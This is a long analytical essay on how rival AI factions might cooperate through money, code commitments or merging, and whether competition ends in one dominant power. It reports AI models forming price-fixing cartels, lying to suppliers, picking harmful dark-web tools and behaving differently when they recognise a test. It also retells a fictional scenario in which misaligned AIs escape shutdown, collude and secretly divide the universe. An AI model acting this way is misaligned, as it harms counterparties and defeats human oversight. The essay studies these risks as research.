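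The short-term profit makes undercutting the cartel tempting. Suppose 30 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine, or divide equally among machines with the same price. If all three models charge $2.15, each sells ten drinks and makes a $6.50 profit a day. A model that charges $2.14 sells all 30 and makes $19.20. But if its rivals then cut their prices to cost permanently, it loses the $6.50 a day it would have made from the cartel, so undercutting pays only if the cartel would have lasted less than three days anyway. With months left to trade, Sol's move makes sense only if it expected its rivals to forgive it or to cheat first.

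Models vary a lot in their willingness to collude. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena games. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. At one point, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

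Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times in September 2026 and rejected it every time. The incentives in the game were much the same, so the difference probably comes from how Anthropic trained the two models. If a few months of development can change behaviour this much, the behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about whether future AI factions would collude.

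Although the cartels had ended, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. A model could succeed without lying, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest score of any model playing alone, $15,515.

Fable 5 also planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier, so that it could influence the competitor's prices while profiting from the sales. A supplier can gain this influence without paying anyone, as long as its customer has nowhere else to buy. Fable 5 still finished behind both of its rivals in the Arena.

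Skill at bargaining also affects how much a trader gets. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read, and let an agent trade for them. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. If this holds for larger deals, two factions with equal budgets could end up with very different amounts of compute or support. The agents also had limited information about their owners' tastes. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

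### Would rival AI factions behave the same way?

One problem with all these experiments is that models may recognise a test and behave differently. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes a vending test in which Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, remembered the paper describing the benchmark. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt. It placed only small orders, lost wholesale discounts and finished 12th. Anthropic's own audits of the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43 percent of transcripts. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Fable 5 gave the second reason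 when it considered not paying refunds to simulated customers.

Whether players sign a contract also depends on their goals. In *CoopEval*, the models tried to score as many points as possible, and their reasoning almost never mentioned beating the other player. Factions racing for a decisive strategic advantage might instead care mainly about who is ahead. Two players who cared only about their lead would have no reason to sign the contract for the prisoner's dilemma, because they would be tied whether both cooperated or both defected.

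The agents also had few ways to take what they wanted by force instead of trading for it. Those running vending machines couldn't rob one another, and Zhang and Shang's agents could receive energy from one another only as a voluntary transfer. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more options in a simulated economy of small businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Losing money changed which tools the agents chose to recover it, and they often chose harmful ones, such as activity on the dark web. An AI faction that was running out of money might likewise start stealing instead of trading.

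The stakes were also small. An agent that broke a deal gained a few points or dollars, and in the longer games its partners could respond the next day. No fine would deter a faction that could gain control of the world by breaking a deal.

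## Could AI systems cooperate without money?

When no fine is large enough to enforce a deal, AI systems might have options that people and companies lack. They could hand everything they own to a jointly built successor, or read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Neither method needs money, though wealth might still affect the terms. So far, both methods exist only in theory, small experiments and fiction.

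### Trade or merge?

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, and miss good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have to manage more people with aims of their own. Dai thought merging could be much more attractive for AI systems. Two systems would build a third, give it an agreed mixture of their goals, and transfer all their information and property to it. They would need to check the successor only once, while building it, which Dai expected to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

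Economists describe goals with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. If two systems have utility functions U₁ and U₂, their successor maximises

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where w is the weight on the first system's goals, between 0 and 1.

LessWrong's *Values handshakes* uses that name for mergers between AIs with different goals. It quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander in which an AI that wants paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks, and both know that the paperclip AI would win a war 60 percent of the time. Suppose they are competing for 100 units of resources and a war would destroy 20 of those units. Fighting would then give the paperclip AI 0.6 × 80 = 48 units on average and the thumbtack AI 0.4 × 80 = 32. If they instead merge into a successor that divides the resources in proportion to their chances of winning, their goals get 60 and 40 units, so both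 do better.

Setting w to 0.6 doesn't guarantee this split. If each unit of resources adds 1 to a system's score, a unit used for paperclips adds 0.6 to U and a unit used for thumbtacks adds 0.4. The successor would then make only paperclips, so the thumbtack AI would not agree to the deal. The formula gives exactly 60 and 40 if each system's score is the logarithm of its resources, so that every doubling of resources adds the same amount to the score. Otherwise, the two systems may have to write the split into the successor's goals.

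Alexander also explains why a merger could be better than a treaty that divides the universe. Suppose half of the 100 units can each make two paperclips or one thumbtack, and the other half can each make one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If a treaty gives each AI half of each kind, together they make 75 paperclips and 75 thumbtacks. A merged AI would use every unit where it works best and make 100 of each. Separate AIs could get the same result by swapping units, but they would have to keep finding swaps and making sure both sides delivered.

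Money could still matter, because the terms of a merger depend on what each side could do without merging. Suppose the thumbtack AI can buy enough chips to raise its chance of winning to 50 percent. Under a proportional split it would get 50 units instead of 40, so the chips are worth up to 10 units to it. If the paperclip AI knows its rival could buy the chips, it may concede the 50-unit share before the thumbtack AI spends anything. But the thumbtack AI's savings improve its position only if chip makers would accept them and nobody could freeze them first.

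Dai suggested that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton. He added that minds that can't build a joint successor, but can rewrite themselves to share a goal, might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Once only two groups were left, there would be no third party, and the merging could stop.

An AI can also avoid paying others by working with copies of itself instead of merging with other AIs. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, pointed out that copies of a single AI with shared aims could run far larger companies than people can, because they would have almost no conflicts of interest. The copies don't need an explicit utility function to cooperate this way.

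### Programs that read each other

AI systems that stay separate might cooperate by making their decisions visible in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. That can change if each player submits a program and the programs read each other's code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

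*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

The simplest program that supports cooperation is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots get 2 points each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither player has a reason to switch. But CliqueBot is fragile, because a single extra space in the other program's code makes it defect.

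DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to k symbols long, that the other program will cooperate with it. Its decision therefore depends on what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

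It is harder to see what happens when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves the circle:

1. Take the statement "two DupocBots cooperate with each other".
2. If a short enough proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
3. The proof system can therefore establish that if the statement is provable, it is true.
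4. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can establish this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
5. So the proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that this works with a large enough limit on the length of the proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a similar result, for a program called FairBot, as a proof of concept. These programs can cooperate in a single encounter without being copies of each other, and they need no court or payment.

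A program's default action when it can't prove anything matters a great deal. CupodBot is the reverse of DupocBot and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot always defects against CupodBot, which still cooperates, so DupocBot gets 3 points and CupodBot gets −1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof. The two must therefore choose opposite actions, and since no program can exploit DupocBot, DupocBot must be the one that defects. An AI that trusts others until it can prove them hostile could likewise lose to one that distrusts others until it can prove they will cooperate.

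Reading code has been less useful in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

### Language models as code readers

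Language models are much better at reading code than the programs of 2013 were. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84 percent of the time, so it wasn't just relying on helpful names. Models had more trouble with programs that made random choices.

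Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive when it helped. Each pair played ten matches, and between matches the agents could see their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own.

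The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often but gained little from it. They took some points from the cooperative agents, which often added countermeasures to their code. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match, then relied more on what had happened in earlier play.

Seeing each other's code allowed agents to cooperate but did not guarantee it in a simulation where better-scoring types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could last, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that only maximised their own payoff replaced both of the other types.

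These games had only two players, and each could see all of the other's code. The models are about a year old, and today's best would probably make fewer mistakes. But even a small error rate matters when the stakes are high. An agent that misjudges one program in eight can recover in a long series of small games, but it couldn't take that risk when handing over its data centres.

Duclaux and colleagues modeled programs that have only partial information about their opponents. Each program receives probabilities for which of eight programs it is facing. It cooperates if the programs it would be willing to cooperate with have a high enough total probability. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, the total must be at least 80 percent. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes.

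More transparency generally made cooperation easier, but the change was sudden. At a caution level of 0.8 and transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At transparency of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, transparency of 0.14 was enough if the programs got information about each other's behaviour, and 0.07 was enough if they got information about how the code was written. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

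The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and wouldn't carry over to real AI systems. More generally, information helps only if it reveals something about behaviour. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, in this case mutual defection. Two AI factions could therefore exchange a lot of information and still have no reason to trust each other.

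### Objections to merging

Dai returned to merging in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, partly to answer the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had hoped that people could live safely among much more capable machines under shared laws, much as retirees rely on the laws of the country they move to. Dai replied that AI systems able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This would be bad for human owners of capital, whose savings depend on those laws. But the discussion that followed raised several doubts about whether AI systems could merge.

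Today's models don't contain a utility function that anyone can copy out and average. Whatever goals they have are spread across billions of numbers in a neural network. Dai replied that a system might need only to isolate the parts of its network that encode its goals, so that a successor could optimise a weighted average of their outputs. Systems whose goals are easier to separate could merge more easily and might outcompete the rest. This is possible, but it requires a method for finding goals inside a network, and nobody has one yet.

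AI systems would face the same difficulty in reading each other's code. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares this to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Marcellino also doubts that proofs about neural networks are computationally feasible (*Joey Marcellino's Shortform*). A commenter replied that superintelligent systems might no longer be neural networks. If so, AI systems may be able to merge only after many of the contests in which merging would have been useful.

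A system could also show its rival different code from the code it runs. Joint construction partly solves this, because both sides watch the successor being built and don't have to trust any existing code. They could also design the successor to serve only one side's goals if the other side failed to hand over its resources. Proving that neither side has kept anything back is much harder. An AI could hide a copy of itself or a warehouse of chips, then use it against a successor designed on the assumption that it would receive everything.

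Even completely honest systems might disagree about how to divide the gains. In the paperclip example, a merger saves the 20 units that a war would destroy. Dividing all 100 units in proportion to the chances of winning gives the paperclip AI 60 and the thumbtack AI 40, but sharing the savings equally gives them 58 and 42. Equal sharing also rewards the ability to do damage. If the thumbtack AI could make the war destroy half of the resources, fighting would be worth only 30 and 20 on average, and sharing the savings equally would give 55 and 45. The thumbtack AI would therefore gain 3 units by making war worse for both sides.

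Secrets add to the problem because an AI that reveals a hidden weapon to get a larger share may lose its advantage, as Japan would have in 1904. Its rival could promise in advance to accept a smaller share if an inspection confirmed that the weapon existed. That helps only if the promise is binding and the inspector can't pass on what it learns. Dai argued that enforcing deals is usually a bigger obstacle than agreeing on them. This fits the case of a country that could surrender for $2 trillion but knows the conqueror would take the money back. If the two merged instead, there would be no conqueror left to take it.

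A merger is more complicated when the two systems have different expectations. Critch has shown that an efficient successor should gradually give more weight to whichever side makes better predictions. Suppose two systems merge with equal weights, and one gives an experiment an 80 percent chance of success while the other gives it 20 percent. If the experiment succeeds, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. So although a merger can end trade between the two systems, each has in effect bet part of its influence on its own beliefs.

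Hanson also objected that agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. For example, two rescue teams that want to save the same hikers may search the same valley if their radios fail. Dai answered that most of the difficulty of coordinating in the real world seems to come from differences in values. He also expected that developers would be able to build minds that coordinate far better than humans, and that competition would favour such minds. But competition can also favour agents that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it, so it matters whether others can detect and exclude them. Both sides could be partly right if coordination improves gradually, because AI systems might share goals with their copies long before they can merge with rivals.

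### What can anyone verify about a model?

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can confirm that two copies of a model are identical. That would be enough for a check like CliqueBot's, but that check works only between copies. Each side also has to confirm that the model it is dealing with is the one that was hashed. The hash doesn't show how the model will behave.

Testing gives some information about a system's behaviour, but only in the situations someone has tried. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a system can behave well on every test and differently elsewhere, as long as it can tell the two apart. Recent models can often tell the difference. Researchers can also look inside a network for patterns linked to particular behaviour, such as deception. Duclaux and colleagues expect this work to help AI agents reason about one another, but researchers can't yet use it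 to certify a large model's goals or what the model will do in every case.

Proofs are practical for much smaller programs. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so nobody had to trust the AI models that wrote most of those lines. Neither this project nor Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's proved anything about the language models themselves.

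AI systems might therefore do better to let small programs make deals for them. Each system could give a short program control over a certain number of chips or a sum of money. A neutral computer could run the two programs together and reveal only the result, so neither AI would have to show its code to its rival. But the commitment would cover only what the program controls. An AI whose program hands over 1,000 chips as agreed could still use the million chips it kept to attack. With today's methods, a binding commitment looks more like an automated contract than a merger, and the asset it controls may well be money.

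### A story in which nobody pays

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario, set mostly in 2027, that depicts how AI systems might bargain if they could make much larger commitments. It illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it.

Three American companies are racing to build superhuman AI, and the Chinese company DeepCent trails them. OpenBrain's model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and so is DeepCent's Deep-1. The two models make contact in China and form something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both work throughout DeepCent. Unlike the systems in Dai's proposal, they keep their separate goals. The partnership lasts because neither could seize power alone. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 becomes the much stronger Deep-2.

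The American government orders Agent-4's shutdown after tests suggest it is misaligned, but copies remain outside American control. The government commits most of the country's AI effort to Elara-3, a model from OpenBrain's rival Elaris Labs that turns out to be aligned.

Agent-4 seeks support from dozens of other governments. It offers them technology and military advances that would let them keep up with the United States, and offers some leaders help with their personal ambitions. The United States threatens trade restrictions against any country that accepts. It also sets aside 15 percent of its AI compute for countries that let American inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4, and gives its closest allies votes on some major decisions.

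Many governments take the American offer. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse it and begin to use Agent-4. They don't want to depend on compute that the United States controls, and a model on their own machines seems like something they can keep. Agent-4 gains influence over their armed forces, and Deep-2 does the same in China.

In December, an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre brings the world close to war. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, and they expect Elara-3 to pull ahead soon. They propose a settlement in which Elara-3 keeps Earth and the three systems divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

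The two misaligned systems end up with three quarters of space, though a split in proportion to their chances would have given them about a tenth. Elara-3 accepts because it wants to prevent the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any of the governments hosting Agent-4. If wealth influenced these shares, it did so through compute and powerful allies.

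None of the three trusts the others to keep the agreement once one of them becomes stronger, so they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run nothing else takes almost a year. Until then, governments shut down about 90 percent of AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The public knows Consensus-1 as the enforcer of an arms control treaty. No humans outside the highest levels of the American government know that it will also divide up space.

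The agreement holds. Humanity spreads through its share of the galaxies, while the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes lose power, having realised too late that Deep-2 and Agent-4 had betrayed them.

Cash plays almost no part in these events. The AI systems never pay one another, and they try to win over governments with technology instead of money. Companies do sell their models to raise capital, and the shareholders of NeuroMorph, the third American company, receive 40 percent of Elaris when the two companies merge. The American government also uses its emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

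This reflects the author's assumptions as much as any argument about money. The main events take place within a few months, which leaves little time to buy chips or build a reputation. Money would matter more in a slower contest. The author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 but ran into problems with it. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo found the course of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he had seen similar ones in the group's strategy exercises.

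### Money, commitments and merging compared

Buying a year of electricity and dividing up the universe are very different deals, so AI factions might well use more than one method.

| | Money | Commitments in code | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Any number, including strangers | Best understood for two | Probably a few |
| Size of deal | From less than a cent to whatever the parties can enforce | Whatever the program controls | Everything the parties own |
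| Trust needed | The money will keep its value, and the other side will deliver | The code on display is the code that runs | The successor has the agreed goals, and nobody has kept anything back |
| Reversibility | A buyer can stop buying but may not get its money back | Each side can change its program before the next deal | Almost none |

Money has the clearest advantage when there are many parties. If each of n factions had to inspect the code of every other faction, there would be n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. Ten factions make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. A seller that accepts a widely used currency doesn't need to know the buyer's goals if the buyer pays first. Mediators like those in *CoopEval* could reduce the number of checks, but every faction would have to trust the mediator.

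Merging is more useful when a few powers would otherwise fight over everything. No faction can put down a deposit worth half of all it might ever own, so a fine can't secure a deal of that size. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals in which, for example, the United States and China agree on fixed shares of future resources before either knows who would win. Such deals are possible only early, because a side that already knows it will win has little reason to share. But the two countries would have to commit before they knew much about what they were dividing, and possibly before anyone could verify an enforcer's goals.

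The consequences of a mistake also differ enormously. A faction that buys faulty chips loses what it paid and can find another supplier. A faction that discovers a flaw in its program can fix it before the next deal, if it survives the current one. Two systems that build a successor with slightly wrong goals may never be able to correct those goals, because they have already given the successor everything they had. Even in the AI Futures Project's story, the three systems are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 will keep their agreement, and they have to wait years to find out.

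## Does competition through money end in a single power?

AI systems could become a single power by agreeing to merge, or one faction could become dominant by outspending the rest. If a faction can spend money on chips, use them to build better AI and earn more money with that AI, a small lead could grow until nobody can challenge it. Rivals can resist by copying the leader's technology, joining forces or getting help from governments.

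### A lead that pays for itself

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, models this process. The title refers to a lead that widens through economic feedback until the follower can no longer catch up. Unlike a leader with a decisive strategic advantage, a leader with this advantage may be unable to conquer anyone.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

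- Technology (x) is how good each side's AI is.
- Deployment (z) is how much of the economy's work the AI does.
- Hardware (h) is how much capacity each side has to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year by these amounts:

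change in x = λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

change in z = λ₂z + ρx − τ × max(z − h, 0)

change in h = λ₃h + μy

The λ terms measure how each gap changes by itself. They are usually negative, because the follower copies the leader and catches up. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI, ρ measures how much further better AI spreads through the economy, and τ measures how much a shortage of chips holds back deployment. The income gap is y, and μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware.

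Sytsma distinguishes four cases, depending on whether chips are scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Plenty of chips | Too few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | The lead grows if technology and deployment strengthen each other faster than they fade | The lead grows if income turns into new chips fast enough |
| Slow investment | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | Income, chips and technology can still reinforce one another, with a delay |

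In the simplest case, investment is fast and chips are plentiful, so y = x + z. Suppose x and z both start at 0.2, which makes the leader's income about 1.5 times the follower's, and each gap by itself would shrink at a rate of 0.1 a year. If β and ρ are both 0.05, each gap loses 0.02 in the first year and regains 0.01, so it shrinks at a rate of 0.05 a year and halves in about 14 years. If β and ρ are both 0.15, each gap loses 0.02 but gains 0.03, so it grows at a rate of 0.05 a year and doubles in about 14 years.

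| Cross-feedback (β and ρ) | Income ratio now | After 14 years | After 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 |

In general, a lead of this kind grows if βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. Here 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, which is more than 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The lead can grow even if the leader's AI doesn't improve itself. But the process can be slow, and this leader would need about 49 years to become 100 times as rich as the follower.

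Money has a more direct role when chips are scarce, because the leader can spend its extra income on more of them. With fast investment, the lead then grows if

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

If β is 0.15 and the technology and hardware gaps each shrink at 0.1 a year on their own, μ has to be above 0.04 for the leader to stay ahead. On Sytsma's scale, that means investing about 4 percent of national income in additional AI infrastructure every year. Above that level, the chip shortage protects the leader because the follower can't afford to build as fast, while below it the shortage holds the leader back and the follower catches up.

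### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 21 percent of the runs, the lead faded. In about 51 percent, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If such a leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend as much in a year as the follower produced in ten. In the remaining 28 percent, the lead grew, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower.

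These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs had a positive value. A positive λ₁ means that better AI directly speeds up the development of even better AI, which in this model always makes the lead grow. The upper limit of 0.5 comes from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress several times faster. To get 0.5 from those estimates, Sytsma assumed that half of the speed-up matters for the economy and that rivals would fail to copy a quarter of it.

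Technology reinforced itself in 96 percent of the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap. The runs where it did not are better evidence about competition through money. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative λ₁, which lets followers catch up on technology. Only 82 of those ended in a 100-fold gap, 80 of them mainly because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. So in this model money can produce an overwhelming winner by itself, but it seldom does so within 20 years.

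A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but did not make leads much less likely to fade. With fast investment, 46 percent of runs with a 3-month head start led to a 100-fold gap, compared with 62 percent of runs with a 24-month head start. About a fifth of the leads faded in both groups.

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. One restricts the leader's access to chips and infrastructure and slows its research. The other keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy, at full strength, prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

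| Policy | Technology reinforces itself | Technology does not reinforce itself |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips, infrastructure and research | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Keep the leader's AI out of other markets | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs. Acting earlier helped most where technology reinforced itself. The strong version of the first policy prevented about a quarter of those 100-fold gaps if the follower acted early, but far fewer if it waited. The follower may not have long to decide, since these runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap.

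The model leaves out loss of control because it assumes that AI systems can do all human work and always do what their operators want. If a misaligned AI took over the leader's data centres, the economic lead would pass to that AI, and neither government would be ahead. The model also can't represent alliances, since it includes only two economies, and it keeps the strengths of its feedbacks fixed. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a growing lead could level off at a very large but finite size.

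### When fighting pays off weakly

Sytsma's rivals compete only by investing. Factions could also fight over resources, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied when rivals can survive side by side with no government above them. His models use a formula for how a contest divides a prize. If the two sides put efforts F₁ and F₂ into fighting, the first side's share, as *The Paradox of Power* writes it, is

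p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ).

The number m is the decisiveness of the contest. If m is below 1, each extra unit of effort gains less than the one before, but if m is above 1, each extra unit at first gains more.

In a simplified version, one side has twice the resources of the other, both spend the same fraction on fighting, and the result determines how they divide everything for the next round.

| Decisiveness (m) | Stronger side's share after one round | Its resources relative to its rival's after three rounds |
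|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 67% | 2 times |
| 2 | 80% | 256 times |

When decisiveness is low, the stronger side can't keep its lead and the two sides drift back towards equality, but when it is high, each victory gives the winner the resources for a bigger one. In Hirshleifer's 1995 model of anarchy, where the two sides also choose how much to fight and how much to produce, rivalry similarly lasts only if extra fighting effort brings small gains and both sides still earn enough to survive.

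The weaker side can also choose to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. Suppose a rich faction has 100 units, a poor one has 50, and each puts 25 into fighting. If m is 1, they split the remaining 100 units equally. The poor faction ends with the 50 it started with, while the rich one loses half its units. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. It weakens as m rises, because the rich side then gains more from raising its effort.

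Hirshleifer also considered formulas that depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. A faction that doesn't fight at all loses everything to any attacker, however weak, under the ratio formula, but keeps part of the prize under the difference formula. A small faction might therefore survive without spending much on defence.

Hirshleifer had treated each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, instead modelled groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others. Contrary to Hirshleifer's result, Hausken found that the balance could survive even when fighting was highly decisive, plausibly because neither group ever fights as hard as it could.

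Human rivalries may be stable partly because of this kind of shirking. Copies of an AI with shared goals would shirk much less, so Hirshleifer's original model probably fits AI factions better than it fits countries. If so, a balance among AI factions would last only if putting more effort into fighting gained a faction little, which is doubtful if cyberattacks can disable a rival overnight.

### Why AI companies could grow larger

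Human companies rarely grow without limit, partly because large organisations are hard to run. Dai argues that advanced AI will remove much of this difficulty. In an exchange with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, Dai adds that monopolies in different industries could then combine and charge each other efficient prices internally.

For example, suppose one company makes all the chips and another owns all the data centres. Customers buy 100 − P units of computing at price P, and neither company has any other costs. To maximise its own profit, the chip maker charges 50 per unit, and the data centre owner adds 25. Customers pay 75 and buy 25 units, so the two companies earn 1,875 between them. A combined company would charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500, so total profit would rise by 625 and customers would pay a third less per unit. If running the larger organisation cost an extra 800,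 the merger would lose money. If AI managers cut that cost to 100, the merger would be profitable.

Shah agreed that these savings could be large but questioned whether they would remove every limit. In his experience of working in large companies, the difficulty was that the plan was too big and complicated to understand, even for people who shared its aims. Copies of one AI could have the same problem. A company that owns every supplier also can't easily tell which of its divisions are inefficient, because it has no outside competitors to compare them with. Dai replied that each division could keep separate accounts and that the company could close those that lost money.

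Economies of scale explain why factions might become very large, but not why only one would remain. If several countries each put a single AI in charge of their economy, they could all gain equally. One country would pull ahead if it centralised while the others didn't, or if its AI was better. Dai quotes the researcher Carl Shulman on how quickly a country could pull ahead when economies double within weeks. If two economies start out equal and one doubles every four weeks while the other takes five, the first will be six times as large as the second after a year.

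Reputation can also help successful agents win more business. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets*, simulated a freelance website where AI agents bid for jobs or trained to improve their skills. Clients couldn't see how skilled an agent was, so they judged it by its price and reputation. When agents could take more jobs at once, as an AI system can by copying itself, those with the best reputations won a larger share of the work.

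Inequality depended heavily on the variety of work. When every job was of the same type, the Gini coefficient was 0.70, which is very unequal. With 64 types of job, it was 0.24, because agents could specialise. The inequality probably came from chance successes that improved an agent's reputation and brought it more work. It can't have come from clever strategies, because the agents in this test acted at random.

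Chiu and colleagues also ran markets with language models. Agents prompted to assess their own skills, study their competitors and plan ahead won about 1.5 times the market share of agents that used the same model with standard prompts. When winning bids were public, agents undercut one another, and the average winning bid fell from 71 to 61 percent of the client's budget. An agent with savings can survive such low prices more easily.

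None of this shows that a real market for AI labour would end in a monopoly. In a comparison of eight language models, each could take at most 3 of the 16 jobs in a round, so none could win more than 19 percent of the jobs. The simulation also leaves out the cost of compute. A real agent doing 1,000 jobs at once would have to pay for 1,000 copies, and its rivals would bid for the same chips.

### Buying out rivals

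A rich faction could try to become the single power sooner by buying its competitors. The economists Morton Kamien and Israel Zang studied this strategy in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* (1990), where the owners of competing firms bid for one another and set asking prices for their own firms. They found that one owner can buy up a whole industry only if the industry starts with few firms, because an owner who refuses to sell benefits when the others sell.

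Suppose several identical companies with no costs sell computing. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. The fewer companies there are, the more each one earns in a year.

| Companies left | Yearly profit of each |
|---|---|
| 5 | 278 |
| 4 | 400 |
| 3 | 625 |
| 2 | 1,111 |
| 1 | 2,500 |

One of the five companies now tries to buy the other four, one at a time. The first owner will sell for no less than 278 a year, which is what the company earns if it stays independent. By then only four companies are left, so the next owner wants 400, the one after that 625, and the last 1,111. The buyer ends up with a monopoly worth 2,500 a year but owes the former owners 2,414, which leaves it with 86, compared with the 278 it earned before the purchases.

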